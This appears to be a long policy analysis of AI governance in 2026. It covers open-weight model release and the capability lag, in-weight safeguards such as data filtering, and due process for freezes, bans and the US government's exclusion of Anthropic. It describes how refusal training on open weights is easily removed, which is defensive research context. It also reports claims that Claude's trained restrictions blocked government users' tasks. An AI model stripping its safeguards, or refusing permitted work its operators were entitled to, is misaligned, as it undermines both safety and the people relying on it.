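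The scores also give a rough estimate of how many months open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a hosted model from April 2026, scored 55.3 on Amazon's private software tasks. Ergo comfortably beat that score, so open-weight models took at most about seven months to catch up on those tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI found similar lags. On its general capability index, the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October.

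Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability more directly. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks and ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched the short-task results of a hosted model released four months earlier, and got about as far into the network as one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares these gaps with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. The simulated network had no human defenders, so the test is a better measure of how the models compare than of their chance of success against a real company.

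A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months, and by longer on the hardest work. AISI cautioned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. If they do, with the lag Epoch AI measured, an open-weight model with those abilities would be due around now, at the early end of Anthropic's forecast.

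### Deciding before the upload

Since nobody can recall published weights, the most valuable check is the one before publication. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and at hacking contests, to estimate what a well-resourced attacker could turn the published weights into. That version did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, and in biology it did only slightly better than open-weight models that people could already download.

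This is a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting refusals. But the reviewer has to anticipate years of attempts by other people, using methods that don't exist yet. A mistaken approval would also be permanent, so reviewers of open weights need a wider margin of safety than reviewers of a hosted model, which the provider can still withdraw.

A government could require such a review. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would give Washington that power. An American law could stop Amazon from publishing a model, but it would have much less effect on Moonshot. China may develop its own control. Sharma notes that Beijing is reportedly considering export restrictions on the weights of its most advanced models.

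A developer can also host a model first and publish it later. Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October, after testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and governments (Franzen, 2026: *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). During the preview, Mistral could still have withdrawn the model or changed its safeguards.

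Three weeks is enough to notice an obvious danger, but it gives outside experts little time to try everything an attacker might. Mistral also kept training the model during the preview. By its own measurements, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%, so the published version was considerably more capable than the one its first testers saw. A proper staged release would involve testing the final version and then waiting before publishing it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights only 11 days after announcing the model, and AISI planned to begin its tests after publication.

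How much a delay helps defenders also depends on their fixes reaching users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them. Delaying a model's release by a month would do little for people who get their software updates two months late.

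### Duties on hosts and limits on hardware

After a model's weights are published, hosting sites can remove the files and cloud companies can refuse to sell access to the model. Sharma reports that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Sharma also reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its export blacklist over distillation by mid-October.

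Removing files from a hosting site makes a model harder to find, which will stop some casual users but not anyone willing to look for another copy. The duty would work better if it applied to a company that runs the model for customers, because it has the same controls over its users as the developer of a hosted model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly recommends that policymakers focus more on firms that provide access to models. Most businesses would rather pay such a firm than maintain their own servers, so these controls could cover much ordinary use.

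Requiring the same checks before every download would have much greater drawbacks. Just Security argues that know-your-customer requirements for open models would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse. The LLaMA leak supports this objection, since honest researchers had to apply for access while everyone else could soon use the leaked copy.

Developers sometimes keep a little control over hosts through the licence. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. This gives Moonshot commercial leverage over companies that want to avoid being sued, but a regulator can't use that leverage unless Moonshot cooperates.

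Hardware is another possible limit, because the largest models don't fit on an ordinary computer. Mistral Large 4 has one trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes in a common compressed format that uses half a byte for each. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the model, and costs about $16 an hour at the rental price assumed earlier. The American remote-access rule starts to apply at about 760 H100s, or 95 such servers. A hardware limit strict enough to prevent private use of this model would therefore cover every small business that rents one such server.

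Restricting chips can still limit the scale of misuse, since one server can run far fewer copies of a model at once than a data centre can. This limits an attack that needs thousands of agents working together more than it limits someone who needs a few good answers. The protection also weakens as smaller models improve. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models that fit on consumer graphics cards performed as well as the best models had a year or less earlier.

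### Safeguards inside the weights

A developer that can't control the file after publication can try to make it less dangerous. The most thorough way is to leave hazardous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the training data. It searched the data for words associated with biological weapons, then used a classifier to judge the flagged documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the total training compute.

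The filtered models had much less knowledge of the hazardous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining (each a small adjustment of the weights) on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after training.

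This is encouraging, but the barrier is mostly a lack of suitable text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model of this size on 300 million tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or less than nine hours on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier. A state laboratory with a specialist library could overcome the lack of text much more easily than an amateur. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool.

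How well filtering works depends heavily on the method. Anthropic also tested filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August 2025. Accuracy on harmful multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The filter therefore removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which would be a weak basis for publishing a dangerous model.

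Filters inevitably miss some documents, so in December 2025 Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tried a different approach. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia so that its knowledge of biology collected in one part of the network, then deleted that part. Retraining the model to recover the knowledge took seven times as many steps as it did when a standard method had been used to make a finished model forget it. The result may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

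Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses without making a model worse at writing software, but fixing a software flaw takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting it. It would therefore be very hard to make a model that is good at programming but useless to an attacker. This is a problem because recent concern about open weights has been mostly about cyberattacks.

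Developers can instead train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Mistral measured an average refusal rate of 96.6% for malicious cyber requests to Large 4, against 51% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 94% for Kimi K3. These rates apply to the models as published. AISI found that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and safeguards barely interfered with its own tests of recent open-weight models. Refusal training on a downloaded model therefore mostly stops people who make little effort to bypass it, whereas a company hosting a model can also monitor accounts and keep improving the safeguard.

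Some researchers have tried to make such safeguards withstand retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues reported promising results in 2024, but later that year Qi and colleagues found that small changes in the test conditions could make apparently durable safeguards fail. Some safeguards on hosted systems have also proved weaker in use than in testing, but providers can replace those safeguards, whereas a weakness in published weights remains in every copy.

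### What open release is worth

Some safety research is impossible without the weights. AISI's researchers need them for part of their work on what happens inside a model. Independent scientists can examine and retrain an open-weight model without the developer's permission, which they couldn't do with Mythos 5.

Open weights also let several companies host the same model and compete on price, and let a business adapt the model to its own data. In AISI's tests, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable hosted models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Lower prices help a hospital check its software for flaws, but they also help attackers.

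The argument for not depending on a single supplier became much stronger in June 2026, when Anthropic had to switch off two models for everyone. The insurer from the earlier example could have avoided most of its backlog by keeping a capable open-weight model on its own servers. Such a business would want the model mainly because nobody can suspend it. Mistral makes the same case to European governments. But Sharma points out that this independence is limited, because a country that downloads today's model still relies on the supplier for the next one.

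Researchers led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani argued in 2024 that the proper measure of danger is marginal risk, the additional harm an open model makes possible compared with search engines and existing models. This is the right measure for a single release, but applying it to each release in turn can hide the cumulative increase in risk, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by about 63%.

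The main argument for restricting the release of weights is that a mistake can't be reversed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that a path between fully open and fully closed release is worth looking for because a released model can't be recalled and its safeguards are easy to bypass. Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous ability two months after launch. If the model is hosted, the developer can withdraw it and limit the harm to those two months. If the weights are public and defenders need two years to adapt, the exposure lasts twelve times as long.

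Restricting American developers alone would be less effective. Just Security argues that it would probably push the world towards Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the United States to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. This could help with users who choose a model for its quality or price, but someone planning an attack would choose the least restricted one. Tech Policy Press notes that there are other alternatives to a ban, and argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

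The case for withholding a model's weights is therefore strongest when no model that anyone can download has the same abilities. Mistral's own chart ranked two Chinese open-weight models above Large 4 at finding and fixing software flaws, so withholding Large 4's weights would have denied attackers very little. Publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have given every attacker abilities that only closed models had at the time.

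## Suspicion, error and appeal

Unlike the publication of a dangerous model's weights, a wrongful refusal or freeze can usually be undone, but only if the person affected learns what happened and can persuade somebody to look at the evidence again. How much the law helps depends on who acted. An American lender that rejects a loan application must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, while a broker or an AI company that turns a customer away generally doesn't have to explain why. Protections are strongest when a government acts, though even these vary a lot.

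### What an authority has to show

| Measure | What the authority needs | Notice beforehand | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC trading suspension | The SEC's opinion that the public interest and investors' protection require it | No | 10 days at most | The SEC on petition, or a court |
| US court's temporary restraining order | Specific facts showing immediate and irreparable harm | Not in an emergency | 14 days, with one similar extension for good cause | The judge, at a hearing |
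| British crypto wallet freezing order | Reasonable grounds to suspect a link to crime | Not if a warning would defeat the order | Usually up to two years | The court that made it |
| US sanctions listing | Reason to believe that the person meets the criteria | No | No fixed limit | The Treasury on petition, or a court |
| EU sanctions listing | A solid factual basis for at least one stated reason | Not for a first listing | Usually 6 or 12 months, renewable | The EU's courts |

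The SEC can suspend trading on little more than its own opinion, which is reasonable because the suspension soon ends. A US sanctions listing is much harsher on the suspect, since the Treasury can act without warning on fairly thin evidence and the listing has no end date.

To get around its ten-day limit on trading suspensions, the SEC issued 37 orders in a row against a company called Canadian Javelin, from April 1975 to May 1976. Samuel Sloan, who traded the company's shares, sued. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the Supreme Court held that the SEC couldn't keep renewing a suspension on the same facts, even if it decided afresh each time that investors needed protection. Congress had also given the SEC power to suspend a security's registration for up to a year, but only after notice and a hearing, which the SEC could always avoid if it were allowed to chain short orders together.

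A suspension can do harm after it expires. When the SEC suspends a share that trades outside the main exchanges, brokers generally can't resume quoting prices for it until one of them has filed new information about the company. Some of these shares never regain a normal market. Similarly, an AI developer might not win back customers who switch supplier during a ten-day suspension.

### Reasons that a suspect can answer

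In October 2001 the EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a UN committee had listed him as a suspected associate of al-Qaeda. Nobody told him what the suspicion was based on. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that warning him in advance would have let him move his money, but held that the EU should have given him reasons as soon as possible after the freeze so that he could challenge them in court.

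The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of the allegations and kept the freeze. The Court of Justice ruled for him again in 2013. It held that when a suspect disputes the reasons, the authority has to support at least one of them with evidence, and the suspect doesn't have to prove them false. The EU hadn't substantiated any of its allegations. By then the UN had removed Kadi from its list, eleven years after the freeze began.

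In February 2006 the US Treasury froze about $1 million in assets belonging to KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated whether the charity funded Hamas. KindHearts had never been on a sanctions list, but the law allowed a freeze "pending investigation", with no deadline. Officials took about fifteen months to give the charity a substantial account of their evidence. In *KindHearts v. Geithner* (2009) a federal judge held that the freeze was a seizure that required a warrant based on probable cause. The judge also held that the late and inadequate notice had denied KindHearts a fair chance to respond. The case ended in a settlement and the charity closed.

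The decision came from a trial court, so other American judges don't have to follow it. It is still the case most relevant to the claim that an authority should be able to suspend access on suspicion. The judge objected that an investigation could keep the charity's money frozen indefinitely without an independent review of the evidence, but did not object to a fast freeze as such.

### Freezes and closures that went wrong

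Stablecoin holders have less protection, because the issuer often acts under its own terms. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for any issuer's freezes. Circle later lifted roughly 30% of its USDC freezes, but that figure isn't an error rate, because it leaves out innocent people whose tokens are still frozen.

Automated screening can block people for receiving money they couldn't refuse. After the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, a prankster used the service to send small amounts of ether to celebrities, and the website of Aave, a lending service, blocked some of them, including the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun. Aave soon corrected this. In 2025 a Texas company, Riverstone Consultancy, sued Tether for freezing about $44.7 million of its USDT at the request of Bulgarian police. Riverstone alleges that the police should have used the official channels for foreign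 requests. Whether or not that is right, a holder in its position has to sue to get an independent decision.

Under the GENIUS Act, an order that an issuer must obey has to identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. Those are good conditions, but they don't apply when an issuer voluntarily agrees to a police request.

Banks have frozen innocent customers' accounts on a much larger scale. In December 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. Customers couldn't reach any of their money at the bank for an average of at least two weeks. Wells Fargo had to pay them $160 million, or roughly $160 each. The bank could have held only the suspicious deposits, which would have left most of the customers able to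 pay their rent.

Account closures can be harder to contest because the bank may not be allowed to explain them. Telling a customer about a report of suspected money laundering can be a crime. But banks also withhold their reasons when no such rule applies. Nigel Farage, the British politician, learned why Coutts was closing his accounts in 2023 only after demanding the data it held on him, which included critical comments about his politics. A law firm's review concluded that the closure was lawful and mainly commercial, but that Coutts had treated him badly. The bank's owner apologised and settled with him in 2025. For contracts made since April 2026, British banks must usually give 90 days' notice and a reasonably detailed explanation, except where they suspect serious crime. Customers can take a complaint to an independent ombudsman.

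### Appealing to the company that banned you

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let users appeal an account suspension, usually through an online form, but the company that imposed the suspension also decides the appeal. None of the three appears to offer an outside tribunal for ordinary users of its chatbot. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for six months after a decision and to take part in outside dispute settlement, but lawyers still disagree about how far the Act covers chatbots.

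Anthropic reports that in the second half of 2025 it banned about 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3.3% of appeals and 0.12% of all bans. OpenAI publishes reports on the malicious operations it has shut down, but it doesn't appear to publish comparable totals for appeals.

A low reversal rate could mean that Anthropic seldom makes mistakes, or that appeals seldom succeed even when it has made one. Many of the banned accounts surely belonged to spammers who never appealed. To help settle the question, independent reviewers could audit a random sample of 1,000 bans, whether or not the users had complained. If they found 20 wrongful bans, that would suggest a total of around 29,000, or 17 times as many as Anthropic reversed.

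### One dangerous user in a million

Even a very accurate test makes many mistakes when almost everyone is harmless. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, of whom one in a million, or 1,200, are dangerous. A test catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The table compares this with a depository that has 1,000 members, one of them dangerous.

| | Chatbot | Depository |
|---|---|---|
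| Users or members | 1.2 billion | 1,000 |
| Dangerous ones | 1,200 | 1 |
| Dangerous ones flagged | 1,188 | About 1 |
| Harmless ones flagged | About 1.2 million | About 1 |
| Chance that a flag is right | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 2 |

The depository's flags are far more likely to be right than the chatbot's because the example assumes that dangerous users are a thousand times more common among the depository's members. The depository also has few members, so it would have few flags to check. Even if only one in a million members were dangerous, which would make its flags as unreliable as the chatbot's, there would be only about one to look into. The depository already knows the member's name, owners and business, so an employee could phone and ask.

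Checking the chatbot's flags at half an hour each would take 600,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 300 people. A second test that was equally accurate, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, would reduce the flags to about 1,176 dangerous users and 1,200 harmless ones. But it is difficult to find tests whose mistakes are unrelated. Two different classifiers may flag a novelist writing about a poisoning for the same reason.

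Appeals wouldn't solve the problem either. Anthropic received about 36 appeals for every 1,000 bans. At that rate, 1.2 million wrongly banned users would file about 43,000 appeals, and the other 1.16 million would lose their accounts without appealing. A provider should therefore treat one flag as a reason to refuse a request or look more closely, but require more evidence before closing an account.

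### How the US government excluded Anthropic

A good recent test of state power over an AI supplier began as a contract dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

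On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

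Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two statutes. Anthropic received notice a day later. On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March.

Anthropic sued in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of the statutes, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's actions under the other statute on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the exclusion under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk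 of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

In her final ruling on 27 August, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing and had no statutory basis for calling it a supply chain risk. The only written rationale was a four-page memorandum, in which the government's main fear was that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation.

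Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the department tests each new version before use. The government didn't dispute this evidence. By 24 March, its officials had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and were warning about future versions instead. A short hearing beforehand could have corrected the mistake.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court read the Act as covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that bad motives weren't necessary. Anthropic trains restrictions into each new version of Claude, and some of these restrictions had already stopped government users from completing tasks. After a dispute about Claude's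 use in an operation abroad, the department also doubted whether Claude would work as needed.

Katsas also found the late notice acceptable. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports his reasoning that an earlier chance to respond wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic had since received the evidence and replied without changing Hegseth's mind. This is a weak test of whether a hearing matters, because an official who has publicly committed to a decision has a strong reason to defend it and may well have been easier to persuade beforehand.

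The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the statutes differ. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the judges disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) sets out Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing work, and that the department acted only when negotiations failed. Lin pointed to the officials' language, and to an email sent the day after the determination in which the department's negotiator said the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

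Katsas has a good explanation for why the department stopped using Claude, but it accounts much less well for why Hegseth told contractors to end even their unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's reasoning was stronger on that point.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The September decision is the latest ruling, but it may not be final.

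### Excluding a supplier and suspending a model

The exclusion protected the government as a customer. The department feared that Claude would refuse to do something, and everyone else could still buy it. An authority that suspends a dangerous model usually fears what the model will do, and the suspension cuts off people who never dealt with the government. The Commerce Department's order in June was a suspension of this kind. It ended after 18 days, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

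Judges also have a particular reason to defer to the military about what it buys. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that the department shouldn't have to accept. That is a fair reason for the department to choose another supplier, but it doesn't justify stopping a hospital from using the same model.

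The D.C. Circuit's reading could even discourage safety measures. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that a supplier is a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". On that reasoning, a developer's power to suspend its own model might count against it. If the AI Kill Switch Act made that power compulsory, a company could lose federal contracts for complying. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but its worry about the breadth of the ruling is reasonable. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the department's terms and risking the label.

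A law on suspending models therefore needs its own definition of danger, based on what a model can do or has done. Otherwise officials could use the law to win a contract dispute.

### Code, models and free expression

One version of the free-expression argument is that publishing code or weights is speech. The other is that using a model is a way of reading and writing, so cutting someone off limits the ideas they can receive and express.

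American courts first dealt with the publication of code in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to post encryption software online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule, and in 1999 an appeals court panel held that it censored publication in advance, gave officials too much discretion and had too few safeguards. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rule before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

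This protection has limits because code also does things. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against a hackers' magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court held that the program was speech, but that the government could restrict what it did when someone ran it, as long as the restriction wasn't aimed at ideas and didn't burden much more speech than necessary.

Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. A programmer can read a page of source code and learn how an algorithm works, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. Researchers do learn from weights by examining them with software, so the argument has some basis. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. It is also unsettled whether using a hosted model counts as speech. In 2025 a Florida judge, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide,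 declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

The First Amendment restrains only governments, so it is mostly irrelevant to bans that developers impose on their own initiative. It does apply when officials use a company to do what they couldn't do themselves. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held that New York's financial regulator would have violated the First Amendment if, as alleged, she had pressed insurers to drop a gun-rights group because of its views. The same problem would arise if an official quietly asked an AI company to cut off a critic.

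The argument is strongest against broad measures, such as a national block on an AI service, which stop millions of people from doing lawful work. It is weak against refusing one user's request for a working cyberattack. Freezing a bond raises almost no such issue, which is one reason financial regulators can act with so little explanation. But they have to treat publications differently. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court let a man who had lost his registration as an investment adviser keep publishing newsletters, which the SEC had tried to stop.

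### When to act before a hearing

American courts decide whether the government must hold a hearing before it takes something away by weighing the person's loss, the chance of a mistake, how far a hearing would reduce that chance, and the government's need to act. Lin used this test in the Anthropic case. She contrasted the case with freezing a suspected terrorist group's assets, where the group may move the money if it gets a warning. Some USDT holders did move their tokens between Tether's first visible approval of a freeze and the freeze itself.

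A user can't carry away access to a hosted model, so the risk there is what the user does during the wait. A simple version of the courts' test makes the choice clearer. Let p be the chance that a flagged user is dangerous, H the harm a dangerous user would do before a hearing, and L the loss to an innocent user suspended for that time. Acting first is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × L.

In the chatbot example p is about 1 in 1,011, so H must be at least 1,010 times L. If an innocent user would lose $20, immediate suspension is worthwhile only if a dangerous one would do more than about $20,200 of harm. If the innocent user is a business that would lose $100,000, the threshold rises to about $101 million. At the depository, where half the flags are right, H only has to exceed L.

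When a user is suspected of seeking help with a biological weapon, the potential harm is so large that waiting would be reckless. In most other cases, the provider can reduce the loss to a customer who turns out to be innocent. If it blocks only requests for attack code, an innocent business loses little, so much weaker evidence can justify acting at once.

### Safeguards that don't delay the first stop

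The legal record supports limiting an emergency suspension to the account, function or model causing the danger. The 2018 Act requires the government to find that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, although the D.C. Circuit let Hegseth choose a "clean break" over studying each use of Claude. A regulator that suspends a model millions of people depend on should have to show that it considered a narrower measure.

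Following *Sloan*, a suspension should also lapse after a fixed time unless the authority makes its case at a hearing. Ten days would be a sensible starting point. The authority shouldn't be able to renew the suspension on the same facts without that hearing.

*Kadi* and *KindHearts* both support giving reasons promptly, in enough detail for the suspect to answer. An attacker could use a full explanation to avoid detection, so the authority may sometimes have to show the full reasons only to the reviewer and give the suspect a summary. The summary must be more specific than "violation of our policies" for the suspect to be able to answer it.

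Someone independent has to review the decision, and the authority that made it should have to start that review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court quickly and prove its case, because many people would give up before suing. That rule would suit government orders against developers but would be unworkable for millions of chatbot bans. For those, internal appeals, random audits and an outside body for serious cases would be more realistic.

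These safeguards still allow a fast stop when an AI agent is breaking into computers, because only the choice of scope has to come first and the rest can follow. The SEC's suspensions take effect immediately, and a judge can grant an emergency freeze the same day. Appointed bodies needed an extra half hour to an hour in the cryptocurrency cases. If that is too long, the operator can act alone to stop the model and ask a panel to confirm the decision within hours.

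A more serious objection is that a procedural mistake might put a dangerous model back in service. Courts can avoid this by leaving a restriction in force while the government corrects its procedure. The Court of Justice left Kadi's assets frozen for up to three months in 2008 so that the EU could do this. Lin's order lists three American cases in which the D.C. Circuit found that the government had given unfair notice but left its designations in force while officials tried again. The latest, in August 2026, concerned Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company.

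Delay in reviewing a restriction is a bigger problem than delay in imposing it. The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case but decided it 206 days after Hegseth's determination, which was 23 days after the department's deadline for removing Claude. A win for Anthropic would therefore have come too late to prevent much of the disruption. An emergency power over AI needs deadlines for both the authority that uses it and the body that reviews its decisions.
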